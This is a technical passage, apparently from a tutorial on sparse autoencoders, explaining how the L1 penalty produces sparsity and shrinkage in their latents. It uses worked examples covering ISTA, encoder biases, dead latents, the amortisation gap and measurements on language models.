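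Suppose the two columns are perpendicular and the projections are 2 and 0.8. The ellipses are then circles around (2, 0.8). With t = 1, the growing circle first touches the diamond at the corner (1, 0), where the second latent is zero. It first touches a disc of radius 1 at about (0.93, 0.37), where both latents are active. With t = 1.5, it first touches the diamond at (1.35, 0.15), partway along an edge, so neither latent is zero. Tibshirani therefore says only that the contact will "sometimes" be at a corner.

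The picture omits several things that matter for sparse autoencoders:

- An SAE usually has more latents than the input has dimensions, so the ellipses have no single centre and become surfaces that extend to infinity.
- With thousands of latents, the solution rarely lies at a corner, where only one latent is active. It usually lies on an edge or a higher-dimensional face, where some latents are zero and others are not.
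- The limit t that corresponds to a given λ depends on the input. With one λ for all inputs, the diamond has a different size for each.
- Two dimensions also hide some effects of correlation. Tibshirani shows that with two standardised predictors, the Lasso coefficients never have the opposite sign to the least-squares ones. With three or more, they can.

The requirement that f ≥ 0 cuts the diamond down to its upper right quarter, a triangle that still has corners on both axes.

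### The Laplace prior

The L1 penalty also has an interpretation in Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior distribution (what we expect before seeing the data) with the data to give a posterior distribution. Suppose that x equals Df plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each dimension, and that the prior density of each latent is proportional to e^(−τ|f|). This is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The posterior density of a code is then proportional to

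exp(−‖x − Df‖²/(2σ²) − τ‖f‖₁)

The most probable code minimises the negative of the exponent. Multiplying that by 2σ² gives the usual loss with λ = 2σ²τ, as *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) shows. A larger λ therefore corresponds to noisier data or a stronger expectation of small latents. For non-negative latents, the prior is the right-hand half of the Laplace distribution. A Gaussian prior gives the squared L2 penalty in the same way.

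The exact zeros appear only because we choose the most probable code. Bach and colleagues point out that the Laplace prior is not itself sparse. It is continuous, so a sample from it is almost never exactly zero. With one non-negative latent, z = 0.3, σ² = ½ and τ = 1, we get λ = 1 and a most probable value of 0, but the posterior mean is about 0.5, which is higher than the projection. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) notes that random draws from the posterior are not sparse either. To get exact zeros from the prior, we would need one that gives zero a positive probability, such as a "spike and slab" prior, which makes the optimisation non-convex.

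*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) contains a stronger objection. Suppose there are n coefficients, s of them non-zero, each observed directly with noise. With a standard choice of λ, the most probable code has an error of order √(s log n), which is close to the best possible. But the full posterior can put almost no probability within a distance of order √(n/log n) of the truth, which is much further away when s is small. This happens because a single Laplace distribution cannot be both narrow enough to push most coefficients to zero and wide enough to allow the large ones. The paper concludes that the Lasso works well because of the geometry of the most probable code, not because of its Bayesian interpretation. The Laplace prior therefore helps to interpret λ, but it gives little reason to believe that the latents follow a Laplace distribution.

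### Iterative soft thresholding

If all columns are perpendicular, soft thresholding each projection gives the best code directly. Otherwise the latents affect each other, and we need an iterative method. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats three steps:

1. Compute the unexplained part, r = x − Df.
2. Add d_j · r/C to each latent.
3. Subtract λ/(2C) from each latent and replace any negative result with zero.

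The constant C keeps the steps small and must be larger than the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Daubechies and colleagues derive the algorithm by adding a term to the loss, C‖f − a‖² − ‖D(f − a)‖², where a is the current code. This term is zero at f = a and positive everywhere else, so a new code that lowers the sum also lowers the original loss. The term also cancels the products between different latents, which leaves a separate problem for each latent that soft thresholding solves exactly. The codes converge to a minimum of the original loss.

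In the earlier example, the columns are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), x = (2, 0) and λ = 1. The largest eigenvalue is 1.8, so C = 2 is large enough. At the starting point (0, 0), the unexplained part is the whole input, and its projections onto the columns are 2 and 1.6. Dividing these by C gives (1, 0.8), and subtracting 0.25 gives (0.75, 0.55). Both latents are now active, although the second is zero in the best code. The next step gives about (0.91, 0.53). As the first latent grows, it takes over more of the reconstruction from the second, which becomes exactly zero on the thirteenth step. The second stays at zero while the first approaches 1.5.

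Thirteen steps is a lot for two latents, and it takes that many because the columns overlap. In benchmarks by Bach and colleagues, both ISTA and a faster variant called FISTA performed worse when the columns were correlated.

Plain subgradient descent doesn't have a thresholding step. It treats the penalty as one more slope and, with step size η, subtracts

η(2(f − z) + λ sign(f))

from the latent each time. Let z = 0.3, λ = 1 and η = 0.1, and allow negative latents. The best value is 0. Starting from 0.3, the two methods give:

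| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA (C = 5) | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgradient descent | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 0.005 | −0.036 | 0.131 |

ISTA and subgradient descent make the same updates until one would carry the latent past zero. ISTA then stops at zero, whereas subgradient descent overshoots. Below zero the penalty's slope has the opposite sign, so the next step moves the latent back up, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps make the swings smaller but do not end them. Even a latent that starts at exactly zero moves to 0.06 on the next step if sign(0) = 0. To keep it at zero, the algorithm would have to choose 0.6 from the subgradients of |f| at zero, which range from −1 to 1.

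In *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, Langford, Li and Zhang (2008) describe the same problem for the weights of models that learn from one example at a time. A gradient update adds two floating-point numbers, and very few such pairs sum to exactly zero. Rounding small weights to zero is risky, because a weight may be small only because it has had few updates. They instead shrink the weights by a fixed amount at regular intervals, stopping at zero, as ISTA does. *Stabilized Sparse Online Learning for Sparse Data* (2016) points out that random variation between examples also easily moves weights away from zero.

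For non-negative latents, the fix is simple. The penalty is then a straight line with slope λ, so ISTA amounts to an ordinary gradient step on the whole loss, after which we replace negative values with zero. That replacement is the ReLU function. Starting from an all-zero code, the first step of ISTA gives

f = ReLU(Dᵀx/C − λ/(2C))

which has the same form as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder: a matrix multiplication, a constant for each latent and a ReLU.

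## How does a network trained by gradient descent learn to output zeros?

An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one pass, and training can only adjust weights and biases that every input shares. The L1 penalty lowers the pre-activations, the inputs to the ReLU, and the ReLU turns every negative one into an exact zero. Computing the latents in one pass is fast, but no encoder of this form finds the right code for every input. A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input also stops learning.

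### The encoder as a soft threshold

For a single column d, the best latent is max(z − λ/2, 0), where z = d · x, as in the previous section. An encoder with weights d and bias −λ/2 computes exactly that:

ReLU(d · x − λ/2)

Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, likewise describe a ReLU with an encoder bias as a one-sided version of soft thresholding.

Gradient descent learns this bias. Suppose the weights stay at d and the bias c starts at 0. On any input that activates the latent, f = z + c, so the loss is c² + λ(z + c), plus a constant, and its slope with respect to c is 2c + λ. This slope does not depend on z, so every active input moves the bias towards −λ/2. With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and three inputs whose projections are 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0, the first five steps take the bias to −0.10, −0.18, −0.24, −0.30 and −0.34. After the fifth step, the first input's pre-activation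 is negative, so its latent is exactly zero. The other two inputs keep lowering the bias towards −0.5, where the three latents are 0, 0.3 and 1.5, as in soft thresholding.

Subgradient descent applied directly to the latents would keep overshooting zero. An SAE avoids this because training changes the pre-activations instead, and a latent stays at exactly zero however far its pre-activation falls below zero.

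Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, used the match between a one-layer encoder and the first step of ISTA to design better encoders. They trained these encoders to predict codes that an iterative solver had already computed. The earlier encoder of Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2010), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, used a scaled tanh function, which rarely gives values close to zero because it is steepest there. Gregor and LeCun replaced it with soft thresholding. When they let training determine the function's shape, they got soft thresholding with slightly rounded corners, which predicted the codes only slightly better.

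A single step is often not enough when columns overlap, because it computes each latent without regard to the others. Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA (LISTA) adds a fixed number of further steps. Each multiplies the current code by a second matrix so that active latents can suppress similar ones. Training sets both matrices and the thresholds. A related design, which updates one latent at a time, reached the same error as the ordinary algorithm with about a tenth of the computation. An SAE encoder corresponds to LISTA without the further steps.

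A one-layer encoder can still do better than the first step of ISTA, because its weights need not equal the dictionary columns. With the columns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) again and λ = 1, the best code for x = (2, 0) is (1.5, 0), but the first step of ISTA gives (0.75, 0.55). An encoder with weights (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) and both biases at −0.28 gives (1.72, 0), which has the right support. For x = (2, 0.5), it gives the best code exactly. Each row of weights is perpendicular to the other latent's column, so neither latent responds to the other's direction. This may be one reason encoder and decoder directions differ so much in trained SAEs. However, complete separation like this is possible only if there are no more latents than dimensions.

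### Gradients for active and inactive latents

An active latent equals its pre-activation, so the loss changes with the pre-activation at the rate given in the previous section, λ − 2d · r, where d is the latent's column and r is the unexplained part of the input x. The penalty contributes λ however large the latent is. The reconstruction error contributes −2d · r, which is negative, and so opposes the penalty, when the reconstruction contains too little of direction d. The gradient for the bias is the sum of these two terms, and the gradient for the encoder weights is that sum times x. If the pre-activation is negative, the slope of the ReLU is zero, so neither term contributes to these gradients.

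Training settles when these gradients average to zero. For the bias, this means d · r averages λ/2 over the inputs that activate the latent. In the best code, d · r equals λ/2 on each of those inputs, but the encoder meets this condition only on average.

Inputs on which the latent is inactive do not enter this average. If d · r is above λ/2 on such an input, activating the latent would lower the loss, but the input does not directly affect the latent's weights. The latent can start responding to it only as a side effect of changes elsewhere.

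### Conditions for sparsity

According to *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), training keeps lowering the average pre-activation when the penalty's gradient with respect to each encoder bias is positive and large enough to outweigh the reconstruction error. This leads to sparsity when the activation function never decreases and flattens out at zero for very negative inputs. ReLU, the sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) all meet this condition, but only ReLU gives exact zeros. Tanh doesn't meet it because it flattens out at −1.

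For an L1 penalty on ReLU latents, the gradient for a bias is λp, where p is the fraction of inputs that activate the latent. The theorem then requires

λp > 2σ√n ‖w‖

where w is the latent's encoder weights and σ is the standard deviation of the reconstruction error in each of the n dimensions. The right-hand side allows for the worst case, in which the error points along w on every input, so sparsity can increase even if the condition fails. It also becomes harder to meet as the latent becomes rarer. With σ = 0.1, n = 512 and ‖w‖ = 1, a latent active on 1% of inputs would need λ above 450. Arpit and colleagues assume data with a variance of 1 in each dimension, so a typical input has a length of about 23, and a λ that large would make the best code zero for practically every input. The theorem therefore helps to explain why latents become sparse early in training, when p is large, but not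 how sparse they end up.

Their experiments give more direct evidence that the biases matter. They trained autoencoders with 1,000 latents on handwritten digits and small image patches, and one of their penalties acted on the slopes of the latents instead of their values. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so this penalty has no gradient with respect to the bias. When the encoder weights had fixed length, changing the penalty weight did not change the fraction of active latents. With sigmoid latents, the same penalty does affect the biases, and sparsity rose with the penalty weight.

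Arpit and colleagues also argue that a sparse encoder needs biases. Without them, the average pre-activation on centred data is always zero, so a latent can be mostly inactive only if a few large positive values balance many small negative ones. But rare, strong features can produce this pattern without biases. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) found that biases made no significant difference to an SAE's sparsity or accuracy on synthetic data. Their data had no noise and 3 of 16 features active at a time, so a bias had no weak false activations to remove.

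### Dead latents

If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, its encoder weights and bias receive no gradient. Its dictionary column receives none either, because that gradient is proportional to the latent's value, which is zero. The latent is then dead, and it can recover only if something else raises its pre-activation, such as a change in the bias b that the encoder subtracts from every input.

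Suppose λ = 1 and the only inputs have projections of 0.3 and 0.4. The bias falls until both pre-activations are negative, and the latent dies. Zero is the right value for that column, but a different column might have captured something that the inputs do contain. The dead latent can no longer move towards that column, so it wastes part of the dictionary. Goroshin and LeCun expected a large penalty to keep many latents at their random starting directions, so they raised the penalty weight gradually from zero.

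An early fix for dead latents in SAEs was resampling, in which researchers periodically find inactive latents and give them new directions. O'Neill and colleagues gave inactive latents random directions every 15,000 steps while training an SAE on GPT-2 Small, but 11% of the latents were still dead at the end of training.

A second repair, ghost gradients, leaves dead latents in place and gives them a substitute gradient. Because the ReLU has zero gradient for negative inputs, the substitute must come from a different function or an extra loss term. Large SAEs now often use an auxiliary loss. Chaudhry and colleagues accept that these methods work but object that they don't follow from the original loss and that they make training take more compute.

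### The gap between the encoder's code and the best code

Even without dead latents, a one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues call the difference between its codes and the best ones the amortisation gap, and prove that it cannot be zero when there are more latents than dimensions. Suppose that an encoder without biases recovers every code with one or two active latents:

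1. Let M be the product of the encoder matrix and the dictionary, so that Mf is the vector of pre-activations for the code f. If only latent i is active, with strength 1, its own pre-activation must be 1, so M_ii = 1.
2. If latents i and j are both active with strength 1, the pre-activation of i must still be 1. It is now M_ii + M_ij, so M_ij = 0.
3. The same holds for every pair, so M is the identity matrix, whose rank is the number of latents.
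4. The dictionary maps every code into n dimensions, so the rank of M is at most n. With more than n latents, this is a contradiction.

Biases do not help if strengths can vary. When only one latent is active, its pre-activation would have to equal its strength whatever that strength is, so its bias would have to be zero.

The encoder can fail with just three features in two dimensions. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart and the encoder uses the same directions without biases. If one feature is present with strength 1, the pre-activations are 1, −½ and −½, and the encoder outputs the correct code, (1, 0, 0). If two are present with strength 1, it outputs (½, ½, 0), which has the right support but half the correct strengths. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4, it outputs (0.8, 0, 0) and misses the weaker feature. An iterative solver with a very small λ would recover all three codes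 almost exactly.

The theorem gives no bound on how often an encoder fails, or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders find the right support for most random codes if their weights start close enough to the true dictionary.

They measured the gap on data generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, by computing the correlation between true and recovered latents. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE, while encoders with a hidden layer had only a slight advantage in recovering the codes.

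They then trained three kinds of encoder, each with 16,896 latents, on activations from GPT-2 Small. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they scored a latent's interpretability by how well a language model's description of it predicted when it would be active. They scored 500 latents per encoder.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
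| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer was more accurate than the SAE and had fewer active latents, even though twice as many of its latents were dead. The iterative method is harder to compare. Its gradient steps never made a latent exactly zero, so the count of 18.6 active latents leaves out values below 0.00001. It also had about half as many active latents as the SAE, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned it for data of this size. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

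The interpretability scores matter because Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder to avoid finding features that the language model itself cannot extract. The scores suggest that a stronger encoder need not make latents harder to interpret, but they don't show whether the language model can use the features that a stronger encoder finds.

### Penalties on a network's own hidden layers

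Researchers also add the L1 penalty to a network's own training loss, usually to make the network faster rather than easier to interpret. The total loss is then the task loss, such as the error in predicting the next word, plus λ times the sum of the absolute activations. For an active unit, the slope of the task loss with respect to its activation replaces −2d · r. Training therefore lowers the activation unless increasing it would reduce the task loss at an average rate of at least λ. Inactive ReLU units again receive no gradient, so they can die as latents can.

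The length of the next layer's weights usually isn't fixed, so the network could lower the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging those weights to compensate. An SAE prevents this by keeping its decoder columns at unit length. In other networks, weight decay limits it by shrinking all weights slightly at each step.

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) applied an L1 penalty to the activations of image classifiers with ReLU units. About half of the activations were already zero after random initialisation. They trained 200 networks on handwritten digits with penalty weights from 0 to 0.01, and accuracy did not fall until about 85% of the activations were zero. To test whether exact zeros hurt training by blocking gradients, they also compared ReLU networks with softplus networks. Without unsupervised pre-training, the ReLU networks had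 a lower test error on all four image datasets, for example 1.43% against 1.77% on the digits. With pre-training, the results were mixed. They suggest that zeros do no harm as long as gradients can pass through some active units in each layer.

Many later language models replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as Swish, which almost never output exact zeros. *ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) switched the feed-forward layers of three existing models to ReLU, continued training with an L1 penalty whose weight rose in stages, and finally set small positive activations to zero. In LLaMA2-7B, 88.1% of activations were zero before this last step and 89.3% after it. The average benchmark score rose from 38.0 to 38.5, but the extra training included instruction data, which may have hidden some loss of performance. The score for code generation rose by 3 points, while commonsense reasoning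 fell by 3. Across the models tested, inference was up to 4.52 times as fast with a program that predicts which units will be active, although wrong predictions can change the output.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and wrote GPU code that skips the zeros. The table compares models trained with their recommended penalty to the same models trained without a penalty.

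| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Inference speed | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

Each feed-forward layer had 5,632 hidden units. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of 911 were active without the L1 penalty, so 84% were already zero. With the penalty, 29 were active, or 0.5%. The number varied a lot between tokens. Fragments of web addresses activated few units, while the first tokens of a text and informative words such as "formaldehyde" activated many.

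The loss in accuracy is small but depends on the comparison. The same model with SiLU, another name for Swish, scored 47.1%, so ReLU and the penalty together lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. With a penalty 1.5 times as strong, the model scored 44.8%, about 1.5 points below the ReLU model without a penalty, according to Cetin and colleagues' detailed results, although they report essentially no loss of accuracy at that strength. They trained on at most 40 billion tokens, so the results may not hold for much larger models or longer training.

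The speed gains are modest given that more than 99% of the activations in these layers are zero. The model still has to compute one of the three matrix products in each feed-forward layer in full to determine which units are active, and the sparsity does not speed up the attention layers. GPUs are also much faster at dense matrix products than at sparse ones. Earlier work often measured speed when processing one token at a time, which is limited by how fast the GPU can read weights from memory, whereas Cetin and colleagues processed large batches. Their gain of about 20% is therefore not directly comparable to the 4.52-fold speedup of Song and colleagues.

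Dead units appeared here too. With the recommended penalty, over 30% of hidden units were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens, and most of these had died early in training. To revive them, Cetin and colleagues mixed a little random noise into the input weights of dead units after every step. This left almost no dead units, while the average number of active units stayed at 29. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%. This gain is about the size of the random differences between their runs, so the dead units may have reduced accuracy very little.

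## How does the penalty make a model underfit?

A model underfits if it fits even its training data less well than it could. The L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) underfit in two ways. Active latents have values that are too small, which researchers call shrinkage, and features too weak to pass the threshold disappear from the reconstruction. Measurements on trained SAEs confirm the shrinkage and show that it usually gets worse as the penalty's weight λ rises.

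### Shrunken latents and missing features

With a single column, soft thresholding subtracts λ/2 from the projection and stops at zero. For λ = 1 this gives:

| Strength of the feature | Latent | Share lost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0.16 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the second row to illustrate shrinkage: the SAE reconstructs ½ instead of 1, although it could reconstruct the input perfectly. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share. The squared error per feature is at most λ²/4 here, but it adds up across features, so an input with 30 perpendicular active features would have a squared error of 7.5 from shrinkage alone.

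The threshold sets weak projections to zero whether they come from interference, where zero is correct, or from a real feature at low strength. If a feature's strength varies, its latent misses the weak occurrences. If the strength never exceeds λ/2, activating a latent devoted to that feature alone would always add more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error, so the dictionary may lack the feature altogether.

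A higher threshold removes more interference but also shrinks the strong latents more. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an example in which a feature is present on half of the inputs. When it is absent, interference makes the projection vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the projection varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the latent has the right size when the feature is present, but it is also active on half of the inputs without the feature. With a threshold of 1, it is active on only about 16% of those inputs, but the encoder subtracts 1 from every projection above the threshold, so a projection of 2 gives a latent of 1. Doubling the latent would correct the average but exaggerate the differences, so that projections of 1.5 and 2.5 would give latents of 1 and 3.

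### Shrinkage with several active latents

When several latents are active, the amount each one loses depends on the angles between their columns. Suppose we know which latents are active in the best code, and let D contain only their columns, which we assume are linearly independent. The slope of the loss with respect to each active latent must be zero:

−2Dᵀ(x − Df) + λ1 = 0

where 1 is a vector of ones. Solving for f gives

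f = (DᵀD)⁻¹(Dᵀx − (λ/2)1)

Without the penalty, the best latents on the same support would be (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀx. The penalty therefore changes them by −(λ/2)(DᵀD)⁻¹1, which depends on λ and on which columns are active, but not on how strong the features are.

For two columns with cosine similarity c, each latent loses

(λ/2)/(1 + c)

The table shows the result for λ = 1 when both features have a strength of 2.

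| Cosine similarity c | Loss per latent | Each latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the columns point in similar directions, reducing both latents removes a lot from the reconstruction, so the squared error soon rises by more than the penalty falls. If they point in partly opposite directions, their contributions partly cancel, so reducing both changes the reconstruction less and the shrinkage goes further.

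The angles also affect which weak features get nonzero latents. A feature with a strength of 0.8 gives a latent of 0.3 when it occurs alone. If two such features occur together and c = −0.5, the input's projection onto each column is only 0.4, so both latents are zero. A feature with a strength of 0.4 gives a latent of zero when it occurs alone, but two of them together, with c = 0.5, give latents of about 0.07.

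The penalty always lowers the sum of the latents, but when three or more are active, it can make some of them too large. In the earlier example, the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). If all three features are present at strength 1 and λ = 0.2, the best code is about (0.86, 0.86, 1.07). The third latent grows because it partly replaces the other two at a lower total penalty.

The penalty shrinks latents even when their columns are perpendicular. With two such columns, each latent loses λ/2. Correlation between columns changes the amount of shrinkage but isn't needed to cause it. Chaudhry and colleagues link shrinkage to violations of the irrepresentable condition, arguing that the penalty suppresses true magnitudes to avoid selecting correlated noise, but two perpendicular columns satisfy that condition.

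### Feature suppression in Pythia-70M

Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to shrinkage in language-model SAEs in 2024, under the name "feature suppression". They started with one feature that equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. If the SAE outputs a when the feature is present, the average loss is

p((1 − a)² + λa)

which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. The probability p only multiplies the whole expression, so a rare feature should lose as much as a common one.

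They then trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, 512, so their penalty weight of 0.002 corresponds to λ ≈ 1.02 in the convention used here. An isolated feature should therefore lose about 0.51. The reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers, and over 99% as long in the last.

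Wright and Sharkey tried to reverse the shrinkage by giving each latent a scaling factor and training these factors without the L1 penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, because training it without the penalty made far more latents active. The scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6%. They also removed 16% of the rise in the language model's perplexity that occurs when reconstructions replace the original activations. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. These gains are modest, but sparsity did not change, since exactly the same latents were active as before.

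The size of the corrections only partly matched the theory. As predicted, weaker latents needed larger scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the latent's average strength. The theory predicted no effect of frequency, but frequent latents needed larger factors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.79. One possible reason is that the theory covers each feature in isolation. When columns overlap, the loss also depends on which other latents are active, and this may differ between frequent and rare latents.

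### The relative reconstruction bias

The length of the reconstruction is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction can be too short even when no latent has shrunk. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the dictionary has only the column (1, 0). The most accurate reconstruction is (1, 0), which is 71% as long as the input. The latent has the right value, 1, but the reconstruction is too short because the dictionary can't represent the second coordinate.

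Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this problem with the relative reconstruction bias, γ. It is the number by which we would have to divide all reconstructions to make their average squared error as small as possible. If x̂ is the reconstruction and E is the average over inputs, then

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

A γ of 1 means no overall rescaling would help, and a γ of 0.8 means the reconstructions should be 25% longer. γ is 1 in the example with the missing direction, and ½ when the SAE reconstructs 1 as ½.

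We can also see why γ falls below 1 in a fully trained L1 SAE. Multiplying all of the encoder's weights and biases by a number slightly above 1 increases every latent by the same factor. At the end of training, this change should no longer lower the loss, so the gain in accuracy must balance the extra penalty:

2E[x̂ · (x − x̂)] = λE‖f‖₁

Here x and x̂ exclude the constant vector b. Substituting this into the definition gives

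γ = E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + (λ/2)E‖f‖₁)

which is below 1 whenever λ is positive and any latent is active.

In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments on a one-layer language model, γ fell further below 1 as λ increased. They also trained SAEs on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. The table shows some of their results for the attention outputs of layer 20. "Loss recovered" measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstructions replace these activations. It is 100% if the predictions are as good as with the original activations and 0% if they are no better than with all these activations set to zero.

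| Penalty weight (× 10⁻⁵) | L0 | γ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329.7 | 0.895 | 96.6% |
| 3 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 83.0% |
| 7 | 15.9 | 0.755 | 75.8% |
| 9 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 69.0% |

The penalty weights are small because this loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions and by the average length of the activations. At the largest weight in the table, the reconstructions are too short and should be 40% longer. Shrinkage causes only part of the fall in loss recovered, because the SAEs with larger penalty weights also use far fewer latents.

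Elsewhere in Gemma-7B, several SAEs had a γ above 1, in one case 2.18, and most of these had only a small fraction of their latents still alive. Since γ should be below 1 at the end of training, these SAEs had probably not converged.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) measures γ on two small models that predict moves in board games. γ was about 0.98 for the chess model and 0.80 for the Othello model, although the two have the same architecture. The paper suggests that differences between the models or their data may explain the gap. It also reports that γ becomes unstable when L0 is close to zero.

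Their standard L1 loss uses the length of the reconstruction error instead of its square. At the best code, each active column d therefore satisfies d · r = λ‖r‖, where r is the unexplained part of the input. With the squared error, the condition would be d · r = λ/2. Shrinkage under their loss becomes small when the reconstruction is nearly perfect, so the λ/2 rule does not predict their results.

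γ has two limitations as a measure of underfitting. It is a single average, dominated by strong activations, so overestimated and underestimated latents can offset each other. It also ignores missing features. If λ = 1 and the input is (2, 0.4), with one column along each axis, the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) and γ is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the second feature were absent.

### The refinement test

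Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, test for shrinkage one input at a time:

1. Run the encoder and record which latents are active.
2. Freeze the dictionary and keep all other latents at zero.
3. Adjust the active latents to minimise the squared error alone, without letting any become negative.
4. Compare the new values with the original ones.

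If the L1 penalty has shrunk the latents, refinement should increase them on average. For comparison, Gao and colleagues ran the same test on TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Refinement increased the latents of the L1 SAEs on average but not those of the TopK SAEs, whose latents also changed less.

The comparison with TopK is important because refinement also corrects errors the penalty doesn't cause. A one-layer encoder makes some latents too large and others too small. Refinement corrects both, and it improved the reconstructions and the language model's predictions for both designs. A lower squared error after refinement therefore doesn't prove shrinkage, but a consistent rise in the latents is good evidence of it.

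Refinement closed only part of the accuracy gap between the L1 and TopK SAEs. It cannot add a latent that the encoder set to zero or improve a badly learned column, so such errors may account for the rest.

### L1 and TopK in a toy model

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a toy model whose true features were known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Because the training loss weighted some features more than others, the model represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10.

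Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8 hidden activations, using three random seeds for each setting. The L1 loss had the same form as here. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some dictionary column was at least 0.90. The table gives averages over the seeds, with the standard deviation for recovery.

| Design | Setting | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
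|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% ± 6 |
| L1 | λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% ± 10 |
| L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% ± 7 |
| L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% ± 11 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% ± 6 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% ± 7 |
| TopK | k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% ± 13 |
| TopK | k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% ± 0 |

Raising λ from 0.003 to 0.1 made the L1 SAE's error almost five times as large but increased recovery from 15% to 77%, so a better fit did not mean better features. An input contains, on average, only about one of the 22 represented features, so an SAE with 15 active latents is combining many columns to approximate a few features.

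At similar sparsity, TopK's error was roughly a tenth of L1's at the higher L0 values and about a quarter lower than L1's at an L0 of 4. TopK was clearly better at recovering features only at an L0 of about 4.

Bal then applied the refinement test to the two sparsest designs, using 5,000 new activation vectors.

| Design | L0 | Reduction in squared error | Average change in active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
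| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The 22.5% rise is clear evidence of shrinkage, especially as the TopK latents hardly changed on average. Refinement also removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's squared reconstruction error. This figure overstates the effect of the penalty, because refinement also removed 64.8% of the error in the TopK SAE, which had no L1 penalty.

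The small size of the model also makes refinement unusually effective. Four independent columns span half of an eight-dimensional space, so adjusting four latents could remove about half of the squared length of even a random vector. In a model with 512 dimensions, adjusting 30 latents could remove only about 6%. Wright and Sharkey's much smaller improvement of 6% to 9% came from a real language model, but their method also had less freedom, because it corrected each latent in the same way for every input. Bal describes the toy results as a calibration for the easy case, not a benchmark for production models.

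### When shrinkage matters

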